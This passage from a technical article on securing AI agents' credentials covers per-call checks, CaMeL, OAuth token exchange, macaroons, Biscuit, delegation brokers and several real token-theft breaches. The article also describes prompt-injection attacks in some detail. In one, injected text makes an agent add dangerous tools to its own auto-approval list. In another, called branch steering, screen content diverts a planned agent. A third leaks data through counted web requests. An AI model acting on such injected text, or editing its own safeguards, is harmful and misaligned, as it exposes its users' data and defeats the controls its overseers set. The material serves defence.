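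Administrators have some control over this drift. PromptArmor's *The risks of connectors in your AI applications* explains that they can enable or delete connectors, and that Claude also has permissions for individual tools. A company could approve a list of tools instead of a whole connector and leave every new tool off until someone reviews it. The list must also record what each tool could do when it was approved. PromptArmor found 12 tools whose classification changed from read-only to able to write, and a list of names would not have shown that change.

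### A check on each call

The same scopes and tool lists apply to every task. The employee's assistant may need to close tickets on Friday, when she tidies up the queue, but not while it files the morning's complaints. A program outside the model can make this distinction if it checks each tool call and its arguments before any credential is used. For the morning's task, it might decide as follows.

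| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search mail received since 18:00 yesterday | Allow | She asked for overnight complaints |
| Open a ticket in the support project | Allow | She asked for a ticket for each complaint |
| Open a ticket in the personnel project | Refuse | The task concerns customers |
| Close a ticket | Refuse | The task does not include closing tickets |
| Send a message to an address found in a complaint | Ask her | She did not choose the recipient |

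Her token and the company's ticket key might be valid for all five calls, so the check must use information the credentials don't contain, namely what she asked for and where each argument came from.

The check has to run outside the model because attackers can influence the model's judgement. Kenney and colleagues want ordinary software to approve each call before their vault adds a key, partly because none of the ten prompt injection defences in a test they cite proved robust.

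The agent also must not be able to edit the rules. Willison describes several attacks in which an agent had standing permission to write files, and injected text made it add more dangerous tools to the list in its own settings file of tools that needed no approval. Because the agent was allowed to make these edits, the list stopped working as a safeguard.

Writing the rules is the difficult part. A company can permanently forbid some actions, such as deleting a customer database, but the table above depends on one employee's request, and nobody can write rules by hand for every request. If the model writes them after reading the complaints, an attacker can influence the rules as well as the calls.

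### CaMeL and its cost

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one step at a time.

1. The first model sees the employee's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that searches for overnight mail, picks out the complaints and opens a ticket for each. It never sees the messages.
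2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the mail.
3. When the program needs something from a message, such as the customer's name or a summary, the interpreter passes the message to a second model. This model can return the requested values but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their labels.
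5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a security policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the employee.

If a complaint contains an instruction to close every ticket, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that closes tickets and the second model can't add one.

The labels matter when the program contains a risky step. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest message, but an attacker sent that message in the supplier's name. The plan is correct, but the address comes from the attacker. The labels record that the address came from a message and that the contract is confidential. If the policy allows only known recipients to receive confidential files, the interpreter blocks the call. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the right to use a value is attached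 to the value.

The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, workplace chat, banking and travel services, with 629 test cases that each combine a task with an injected instruction. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, against 84% for an agent with no defence. An earlier version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL. In the median task, CaMeL's models also processed and produced nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent, which makes tasks slower and more expensive.

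The guarantee means injected text can't change the plan or send data where the policy forbids it, provided the interpreter has no bugs and the policy is right. A person still has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the employee will keep getting approval requests and may start to approve everything.

Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, the first model can't write the plan without reading the email. CaMeL's design excludes such tasks deliberately, because a system that takes its plan from an email will also take it from an attacker's email. A benchmark with many such tasks would show a larger loss than AgentDojo does.

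Later work found that planning in advance reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before choosing each action, which conflicts with a fixed plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had the trusted model write a complete plan with branches for the situations the agent might meet. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They also found a new weakness, which they call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can change what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a branch that serves the attacker's purpose. Because that branch is a legitimate part of the plan, a check for unplanned steps would not detect the attack.

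### When the task needs the harmful action

Branch steering is one form of a more general problem. A check on each call can reject actions the task doesn't need, but sometimes the attacker wants an action the task does need.

Suppose the employee lets her assistant refund customers whose goods arrived damaged. A false complaint about a broken lamp would then lead to a refund. The complaint doesn't need to contain an instruction to the model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would let it through. The company can use the same measures it would use against customers who lie to its human staff, such as setting a maximum refund, checking claims against delivery records, or having a person approve large amounts.

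A similar risk remains in the GitHub case. An agent whose token covers only the public repository can't reveal private code, but it can still write to the public repository, because fixing bugs requires it. An attacker could report a real bug and suggest a fix that introduces a security hole. If the agent adopts the suggestion, its pull request looks like the bug fix the user asked for. The permissions and the arguments of the call also look normal, so a reviewer has to examine the code itself.

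Permitted actions can also leak data through their timing or number. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that if a plan fetches a public web page once for each unit of a private number, anyone who counts the visits learns that number. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* describes a related weakness, which the security company Radware used to get ChatGPT to leak private text one character at a time by opening a series of unaltered web addresses. OpenAI fixed it in December 2025. Checking each call alone will miss a leak spread over many calls, so checks also need to track how often the agent contacts an outside address and what it read beforehand.

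CaMeL and similar designs give no protection against an attacker who has taken over a user's account, because they treat the user's request as trustworthy and derive the permitted actions from it. In the Codex case, the researchers were writing the requests. If CaMeL had been running, it would have planned the pull request they asked for and kept any text in the repository from interfering with it.

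Against such an intruder, a company needs rules that don't depend on the request. It could require a fresh login, with a second factor, before an assistant exports many messages or first opens a sensitive repository in a session. It could also refuse some calls from an unfamiliar device, even if the assistant's session is valid. An agent that works while the employee is asleep can't ask her to log in again, so the company must either give the agent less access or accept that whoever controls her account will have the same access as the agent.

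## Passing authority from an orchestrator to other agents

The employee's assistant may consist of several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, plans the work in the orchestration layer and can hand parts of a task to the others, called sub-agents. To handle the morning's complaints, it might start a reading agent to find them in the mailbox and a filing agent to open the tickets. The reading agent might send foreign-language messages to a translation tool that another company runs.

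The easiest arrangement is to give all three agents the orchestrator's own tokens. Suppose the employee has allowed the assistant to read and send mail and to open, edit and close tickets.

| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do with the orchestrator's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading agent | Read overnight mail | Everything the assistant can |
| Filing agent | Open tickets in the support project | Everything the assistant can |
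| Translation tool | The text of some messages | Everything the assistant can |

An attacker can now pick the weakest of the three. The translation tool doesn't need mailbox access, but anyone who breaks into its operator's systems can copy a token that lets them read and send the employee's mail. The reading agent doesn't need ticket access, but it reads text from strangers, and an instruction injected into that text could lead it to close every ticket in the queue.

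As with a shared API key, the company can't tell from the ticket tool server's log which of the three sent a request, because the token identifies only the employee and the assistant. The company can't block only the translation tool either, because revoking its token also stops the orchestrator and the other agents.

### Trust in sub-agents and in the model

Developers who share an orchestrator's tokens with its sub-agents assume that the sub-agents are as trustworthy as the orchestrator. That is reasonable if all the agents run inside one program with shared memory, since an intruder who can run code there could read every token anyway. Separate tokens would still help against injected text, which changes the requests a model generates but doesn't by itself give access to the program's memory. The assumption is much weaker when sub-agents run on other machines, use other companies' tools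 or read untrusted material that the orchestrator never receives.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose judging a system's security by what happens when an attacker controls everything the model writes, rather than relying on the model to refuse improper requests. Under this test, the agent should still be unable to exceed the authority it received or to use a stolen token from another machine, and its actions should leave a record of who was responsible.

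To illustrate the problem, they built a basic agent system that gave every sub-agent and tool the same broad bearer token and let the model decide which actions were proper. They then tried four attacks: using an agent's legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose, replaying a stolen token, getting an agent to use permissions its task didn't require, and taking over a sub-agent. All four were bound to succeed, and did, because the model's judgement was the only safeguard and the test put the model under the attacker's control. The result doesn't show how often a real model would give in, although the agents in the METR and Okta cases did.

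### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

OAuth has a standard way to give the filing agent its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) describes a request in which a client presents one token to the authorization server and receives another. If the same authorization server issues tokens for both tool servers, the exchange could run as follows.

1. The orchestrator sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the employee as the person for whom the work is done. It adds an actor token, which identifies the filing agent.
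2. It names the ticket tool server as the place where the new token should work, and asks only for permission to open tickets.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and the identity of the client that sent them. It then applies its own policy on who may act for whom.
4. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new token, and the orchestrator gives it to the filing agent.

The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the filing agent receives a token that identifies only the employee, so the ticket tool server can't distinguish the agent from her. The token may still have a narrow scope and a short life. Under delegation, the token identifies both the employee and the agent, so the tool server can determine that the agent is acting for her.

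A delegation token records the acting party in a field called "act". These are the main fields in the filing agent's token, with the addresses shortened.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sub | employee-4821 | The person for whom the agent acts |
| aud | ticket-tools.example | The only server that should accept the token |
| scope | tickets:open | Permission to open tickets |
| exp | 1791364200 | Expires at 09:10 UTC on 7 October 2026 |
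| act | filing-agent.example | The agent acting now |
| act, inside the first act | assistant.example | The orchestrator, which acted before it |

The tool server can now record the filing agent's name in its log and refuse agents that should not handle tickets. A related field, "may_act", can appear in the employee's token to name a party that may act for her. The authorization server can check this field before issuing a token.

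Under RFC 8693, a service that receives the token may base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors are only for information. A company therefore can't use them to enforce a rule such as "refuse any request that came through the translation tool", although an investigator can read them afterwards.

The standard also leaves the important restrictions to whoever runs the authorization server. It allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it. It also permits exchanges by clients that haven't proved their identity, and Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others. The standard doesn't link the two tokens after the exchange, so if the company revokes the employee's original token, the filing agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company's software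 passes the revocation on. This is less serious when the new token is short-lived, as in one of the RFC's examples, where it lasts a minute.

In the employee's company, the chain of names also stops at the tool server, because the ticket system still receives only the company-wide API key. Token exchange would carry the names through to the ticket system only if that system accepted the exchanged tokens.

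### Macaroons

Token exchange needs an authorization server at every hand-over. A macaroon is a bearer token that its holder can narrow without contacting another system, which is called attenuation. Each restriction is a caveat, a condition that the service being accessed checks on every request. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed the token for cloud services, where one service often has to give another limited access to a third.

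The signature depends on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a value of fixed length. Anyone who has the key can compute the value, but nobody can work back from the value to the key. A macaroon's signature starts with the identifier and takes in one caveat at a time:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

K is a root key that only the issuing service knows. The identifier, id, is public and lets the service find K again. The caveats are c₁, c₂ and so on, and each signature becomes the key for the next. The macaroon contains the identifier, every caveat and only the last signature. (The full definition also mixes a constant into each ordinary caveat, which doesn't affect the argument.)

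Suppose the ticket tool server issues a macaroon to the orchestrator, which restricts it further for the filing agent.

| Added by | Message | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket tool server | grant-7 (the identifier) | s₀ = HMAC(K, "grant-7") |
| Ticket tool server | user = employee-4821 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "user = employee-4821") |
| Ticket tool server | time < 10:00 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 10:00") |
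| Orchestrator | project = support | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "project = support") |
| Orchestrator | operation = open | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "operation = open") |

The orchestrator receives the identifier, the first two caveats and s₂. It computes s₃ and s₄ itself, then gives the filing agent the identifier, all four caveats and s₄.

At 09:30 the filing agent asks to open a ticket in the support project and sends its macaroon with the request. The tool server uses the identifier to look up K and recomputes the chain. The result matches s₄, so nobody has altered the macaroon. The server then checks the four caveats against the request. All four hold, so it opens the ticket. If the agent asked to close a ticket instead, the signature would still match, but the server would refuse because the last caveat would be false.

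An injected instruction might lead the filing agent to try to remove that last caveat. If the agent deletes it, the tool server will compute the chain only as far as s₃ and require s₃ as the signature. The agent has only s₄. It can't work back to s₃, because s₃ is the HMAC key that produced s₄ and an HMAC key can't be recovered from its output. Changing the caveat to "operation = close" fails for the same reason, because the new signature would be HMAC(s₃, "operation = close"). To drop the restriction to the support project, the agent would need s₂, which is one step further back.

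Adding a caveat requires only the signature the agent already has. If the filing agent hands one ticket to a helper, it can compute s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "time < 09:35") and pass on a macaroon that expires five minutes later. The server requires every caveat to hold, so a helper that adds "time < 12:00" is still bound by the earlier limits.

The protection depends on the orchestrator keeping s₂ to itself. If the orchestrator saves its own macaroon in notes that the sub-agents can read, the filing agent can take that macaroon and use its wider permissions. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief who copies the filing agent's macaroon can open support tickets until 10:00, unless a caveat ties it to something the thief doesn't have.

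Access to the employee's mail requires a separate macaroon issued by the mail tool server. Whoever checks a macaroon needs its root key, and anyone with that key can also create a macaroon with no caveats, so a service can't safely share it. Birgisson and colleagues regard this as the main disadvantage of their design compared with public-key credentials.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the orchestrator might let the filing agent close a ticket only if an approval service confirms that the employee agreed. The caveat then contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the approval service and one for the ticket tool server. The approval service asks the employee and, if she agrees, issues a second macaroon whose signature starts from that key. The filing agent binds this macaroon to the first, for instance by hashing their signatures together, so that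 a dishonest recipient can't reuse the approval elsewhere. It then sends both macaroons to the tool server, which uses its own copy of the key to check the second one. The two services don't need a direct connection.

### Biscuit tokens and the lack of a common format

Biscuit, an open token format now developed at the Eclipse Foundation, also lets a holder add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer signs the token's first block, which includes a public key for verifying the next block. The token also carries the matching private key. To add a block, a holder puts a new public key in it, signs it with the private key from the token, and replaces that private key with the one that matches the new public key. The next recipient can't remove the block, because that would require the private key the previous holder discarded.

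Any service with the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit token but can't use that key to create one. One issuer could therefore supply the mail and ticket tool servers with tokens that both can verify. The servers would still have to agree on what each restriction means.

Macaroons have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) cites in his talk slides as a reason not to use them, along with the quirks of the library that most people copy. He also shows how they can fit into OAuth. A holder can add OAuth fields, such as scope, audience and expiry, as caveats, and when a service checks the token with the authorization server, the server returns the earliest expiry.

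Narrowing a token offline makes hand-overs harder to track. In a token exchange, the authorization server takes part in each hand-over, so it can refuse or log it. When the orchestrator derives a macaroon, no other party learns of it. The tool server later sees the caveats but can't tell who added them. Dantuluri and Sundi rate macaroons as fully meeting their requirement that authority be traceable to a person's grant at every hop. That rating seems generous, because the chain proves where the authority came from but not which agents handled it, unless the caveats name them.

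### What agent frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight properties that a multi-agent system should have. Authority should be traceable to a person, never widen when it is handed over, be usable only by its holder, expire soon and be revocable. Keys should change automatically, logs should be complete and hard to alter, and software outside the model should decide what to allow.

They compared three popular kits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the MCP authorization rules with this list. The methods differed, so some results are stronger evidence than others.

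| System | What Dantuluri and Sundi did | Attacks that the defaults prevent | Requirements that the defaults meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Replay of a stolen token, in part | One in full, five in part |

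In the LangGraph test, a script stood in for the model and issued calls outside the agent's task, and the framework ran them. The test shows what happens once a model goes wrong. For CrewAI and AutoGen, the finding is that the code contains no check that a call falls within the agent's task. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so the missing checks are features a developer has to add, not bugs. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit in which Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other kits.

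MCP does better because its OAuth tokens expire soon and specify an audience, but it has no rule for narrowing a token when one agent passes work to another. Its exact score is uncertain because two of the paper's tables rate it differently. One gives it partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for logging, and the later one does the reverse. An analysis of the specification also can't show what operators have deployed.

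### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program through which every tool call must pass. It combines several of the mechanisms above.

1. Each agent proves its workload identity, a cryptographic identity for the running program.
2. The person's grant becomes a token that lists what the task allows.
3. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent.
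4. Before each tool call, the broker verifies the token and its restrictions without consulting the model, and records the chain of agents in a log.
5. If the company revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

The tokens resemble macaroons, but only the broker can narrow their permissions. A sub-agent has to ask the broker for each hand-over, as in a token exchange, so the broker has a record of hand-overs that it would not have if agents narrowed tokens offline.

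The broker blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against the basic system. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, in which Dantuluri and Sundi's methods included forging tokens, removing or widening restrictions, replaying a stolen token, using an expired one, and trying to pass on a token that belonged to another agent. One further attack succeeded, as they had expected. An attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could use the victim's token.

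They also sent the broker 200,000 random or altered tokens, and it accepted none. If a signature is 128 bits long, as Birgisson and colleagues suggest for macaroons, a random guess succeeds about three times in 10³⁹ attempts, so any correct implementation would reject all 200,000. The test is useful for finding mistakes in the code that reads tokens, but it adds little to what is already known about HMAC.

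To measure how much an attacker could reach from a compromised sub-agent, the team generated 2,000 random cases of delegation in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every case with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

Both figures follow from how the team set up the environment. The shared token opened everything by definition, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the program handed out. In an environment of 81 actions, the same tasks would have produced a ratio of 54 to 1 instead of 5,400 to 1. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and instead stress that the attacker's reach with a broker depends on the task and doesn't grow as the company connects more tools. That holds as long as someone defines the tasks narrowly. Real shared tokens are also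 usually less powerful than the one in the test, since a token like the employee's mail token opens only one mailbox.

On a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange about 5.4, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Those timings come from a program of about 160 lines, and a broker on another machine would add network delays. Dantuluri and Sundi say the greater burden is running the broker and the identity system it relies on.

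Both of them work at VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents called LLM Shield. The broker in the tests is a separate program, so the results don't measure the product. They have not released the broker's code, so others can't repeat the tests without rebuilding it. They also haven't connected it to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. A company that connected it to a framework would have to translate every real tool call into the broker's simple pairs of tool and resource, and a mistake there could let a harmful call through.

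Even with a perfect broker, a hijacked agent can misuse the permissions it was granted, so a false complaint could still lead the filing agent to open a misleading ticket. The claim to have blocked the confused deputy is therefore too broad, because the broker stops only misuse that falls outside the grant. Per-call checks can catch some of the rest. The broker does limit what an attacker can do. In the example, the reading agent could no longer close tickets, whatever instructions a complaint contained.

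### Chains between organisations

A broker or authorization server can issue tokens only for services that trust it. Suppose the ticket system accepts OAuth tokens but belongs to a supplier with its own authorization server. It would not accept a token from the employee's company. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single hand-over well but lacks a way to verify a longer chain.

The proposal closest to completion, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), combines token exchange with an existing standard for signed grants. Its flow would work as follows for the filing agent.

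1. The agent finds out which authorization server the supplier uses.
2. It presents its token to its own company's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's server.
3. The company's server signs the grant and returns it. In the draft's example, the grant is valid for 60 seconds.
4. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server.
5. That server verifies the signature, works out which user the grant refers to and issues an access token of its own.
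6. The agent uses this token at the ticket system.

The supplier's server must refuse if it can't identify the user. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that a grant name only one authorization server, so that the supplier can't present it to a third organisation. The IETF approval notice mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, a login server.

The identity assertion grant, which developers also call Cross-App Access, applies this pattern to a common situation in business software, where both applications already let employees log in through the same company identity provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how the AI application can use evidence of the employee's login to obtain an access token for the other application through that provider. The company can therefore use the identity provider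 as a central place to control which applications connect.

Transaction tokens work only inside one trust domain, such as a company's own network. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the service that receives an outside request exchanges the request's access token for a signed record of who made the request and what it is for. For a complaint, the record might name the employee, the support project and the opening of one ticket. Each internal service passes the record on unchanged and can check that nobody has altered it.

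This resembles the shared credential at the start of the section, since all the services receive the same token, but it covers one transaction and lasts minutes at most. A compromised service can still replay it within that time, and the draft says that the token does not resist replay. A service can reject a transaction number it has seen before, but copies of the service on different machines would need a shared record of those numbers. The token's scope also doesn't narrow as it moves from service to service.

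Several proposed extensions would carry more information about agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain, and offers six ways to do so. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate field for the delegation history. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give the existing "act" field the same meaning in every type of token. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add the agent, and the person or system that started it, to transaction tokens. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, 2026) would let transaction details pass to another organisation.

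These documents have very different standing. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, and its publication implies no endorsement. A working-group draft has the support of a group of specialists but can still change. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and the cited versions by Liu and colleagues and by Raut have expired.

| Mechanism | Covers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | One exchange at an authorization server | Published as a Proposed Standard |
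| Identity chaining | Hand-overs between organisations | Draft 17 approved and awaiting publication as an RFC in August 2026 |
| Identity assertion grant | Applications with a shared identity provider | Working-group draft 04, May 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Services within one trust domain | Working-group draft 11, July 2026, not yet submitted for approval |
| Proposals by Prasad and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, McGuinness, Raut and Fletcher | Records of agents and longer chains | Individual drafts |
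| Macaroons | Offline narrowing for one service | Research design with no formal standard |
| Biscuit | Offline narrowing, checked with a public key | The project's own specification |

A company can therefore use token exchange now, and identity chaining where its software already supports it, but different suppliers may record a chain of agents in incompatible ways. The supplier in the example must also rely on the company to identify who is acting. The supplier's server accepts any grant that carries the company's signature, and the company's authorization server may add, remove or change the details it passes on. An intruder who controlled the authorization server could name any employee in a grant, and the signature would still be valid.

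## Breaches of services that store many customers' tokens

The company behind the employee's AI application may store its customers' connector tokens itself or leave this to an integration service, which also obtains and renews tokens and calls outside services for many applications. An intruder who breaches either company can collect tokens for thousands of accounts without deceiving any users.

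An integration service has to send the token itself to the mail provider, so it must store the token in a form it can recover. It can't keep only a hash, as a website can with a password, because a hash is only useful for checking a password that someone submits. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes how one such service, built for AI agents, encrypts the tokens it holds. For each tool call, the service starts a separate container and attaches the token there before sending the request to the outside service. A thief who copies only the database can't read the encrypted tokens, but an intruder who can run code where the service decrypts or attaches tokens can read them.

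The mail provider has little reason to suspect a request made with a stolen token, because it appears to come from an application that the employee approved. Integrations also tend to read many records at a time, so a thief's bulk copying can look normal.

### An earlier warning about IFTTT

Researchers described this risk before AI agents were common. The trigger-action platform IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs users' rules, such as "when a customer's message arrives, open a ticket", using OAuth tokens it holds for each user's accounts. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) warned that an attacker who broke into such a platform could use many people's tokens to control their devices and data.

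Their alternative design gives the platform only tokens that work for one rule. With the ticket rule, it would work as follows.

1. An application on the user's own device obtains a broad token from each service and keeps it there.
2. When she creates the rule, her device uses the broad tokens to obtain narrow ones for that rule, and sends only the narrow ones to the platform.
3. When a customer's message arrives, the mail service signs a statement that this has happened.
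4. The platform sends the statement and the narrow token to the ticket system, which verifies both and opens the ticket.

An intruder on the platform could not close tickets, and could open one only if a message had arrived. In the team's tests, the design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule. However, the services at both ends would have to support the new tokens. The broad tokens remain a risk on users' devices, though a thief would have to steal them from one user at a time.

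An AI agent is harder to limit this way because the employee's assistant decides what to do after reading her mail, whereas a rule has a fixed trigger and action. The integration services in the following cases held tokens that gave much broader access than a single rule would need.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI marketing chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases.

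In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesloft says an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user, set up workflows (automated jobs) and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

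Salesloft based this account on an investigation by Mandiant, but CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub. Salesloft's account gives no date for the move into AWS, but Jaime Blasco, the technology chief of Nudge Security, put it at around July in Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk*.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the attacker used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the records in the main tables, then copied users' details and support cases. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but this did not affect the logs.

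The attacker then searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe he mainly wanted credentials. Support cases can contain them because customers sometimes include a working key when they report a fault.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Attackers had first misused the stolen tokens at least 12 days earlier. Revocation ended the exports, but an AWS key copied from a support case would keep working until its owner replaced it. Google therefore advised affected companies to search their Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

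Salesloft first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken Drift Email tokens and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to accounts linked to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read mail in other accounts at the same companies.

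Blasco told Petri that the breach had probably affected more than 700 companies. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) goes further and describes the applications of more than 700 organisations as compromised. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September 2025. The figure of 700 is best read as the number potentially affected, because a company whose token the attacker stole did not necessarily lose data.

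### Okta's restriction to known addresses

Okta kept its data even though the attacker had its token. Petri attributes this to a rule that allowed access to Okta's Salesforce account only from known network addresses, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) confirms it. In its logs, Okta found attempts to use a Drift token to access its Salesforce account. Salesforce had refused them because they came from an address that wasn't on Okta's list. Okta later compared the attempts with the details Google had published and concluded that they were part of the same campaign.

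The evidence is Okta's own reading of its logs, and Okta sells access controls. But its explanation is specific and fits how the attack worked. The attacker used copied tokens on his own machines and rented servers, and Google's list of his addresses includes exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A check on the source address would reject requests from these addresses even if the token was valid.

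For this check to work, Drift had to send its requests from a stable range of addresses and tell customers what it was, Salesforce had to let customers restrict an application to such a range, and Okta had to set up the restriction before the attack. Drift had published its addresses beforehand, so other customers could have set up the same restriction, but Okta says many online services don't offer this option. Okta also says its own set-up at Salesforce, which covers employees' logins as well as applications, took significant effort.

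Okta reports that the same measure protected it again in late 2025, when attackers stole Salesforce tokens from Gainsight, which makes customer-management software.

An address restriction fails if the attacker can send requests from the integration service's own servers, because those requests come from an approved address. It also requires addresses that rarely change. (Okta recommends tying tokens cryptographically to the client as well, which doesn't depend on addresses.)

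### Context.ai and Vercel

In the Drift case, the attacker used most of the stolen tokens to copy data from the accounts those tokens gave access to. The breach at Context.ai shows how an attacker can use a token for one person's account to reach her employer's systems.

In June 2025, Context.ai launched AI Office Suite, a workspace where agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could let the agents act in their other applications through a connection run by another company. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment in March 2026. The company hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer, and shut down the environment and the product.

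A month later, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, gave Context.ai information that led it to conclude that the intruder had probably also stolen OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users before the shutdown. The intruder appeared to have used one of them to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Closing the AWS environment could not revoke that token at Google.

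Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings allowed this. Vercel (2026) describes what happened next.

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. Through it, he got into the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, he reached an internal Vercel environment.
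4. He listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive.

Developers often keep API keys and database passwords in such variables. Vercel encrypts all of them in storage, and customers can mark some as sensitive so that nobody can read them back. Anyone with enough access, including this attacker, can read the others. Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It warned customers that deleting a project would not make a stolen secret safe, because the secret could still give access to the database or service it was for.

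Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the stolen token to control of the employee's account. Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai points to Vercel's permission settings. These explanations are compatible, since the theft and the broad permissions both contributed.

Other details are less certain. An early version of Trend Micro's analysis dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024. A later version puts it at about February 2026, when the Lumma infostealer reportedly infected a computer at Context.ai. Context.ai's statement doesn't mention an infostealer. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected the attackers had used AI to work faster, because of how quickly they seemed to move. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters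 offered the stolen data for sale, but the group denied involvement.

Vercel estimates that the compromise of Context.ai's Google application might have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel closed its own incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosing it.

### Composio

Composio holds tokens for the users of many agent applications. In May 2026, an attacker got in through one of the company's own AI agents.

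According to Composio (2026), the attacker tried many combinations of exploits until one gave him access to an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's systems and reported broken connectors. He used this tool to reach the automated systems that repair connectors. He then registered malicious tool definitions in the environment where Composio runs tool calls, and ran his own code there. Composio attaches customers' credentials in that environment, so encrypting tokens in storage would not have protected those in use.

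The monitoring agent needed enough access to find and report faults, and the repair systems needed enough to fix them. The attacker misused the access of both, making them confused deputies. Composio has not published the exact flaw the attacker used to get in.

Composio lists 5,001 affected GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and at most a few dozen across all other services, some of them its own test accounts. It puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held roughly 1.7 million. Composio also states that the impact beyond the listed connections is unknown.

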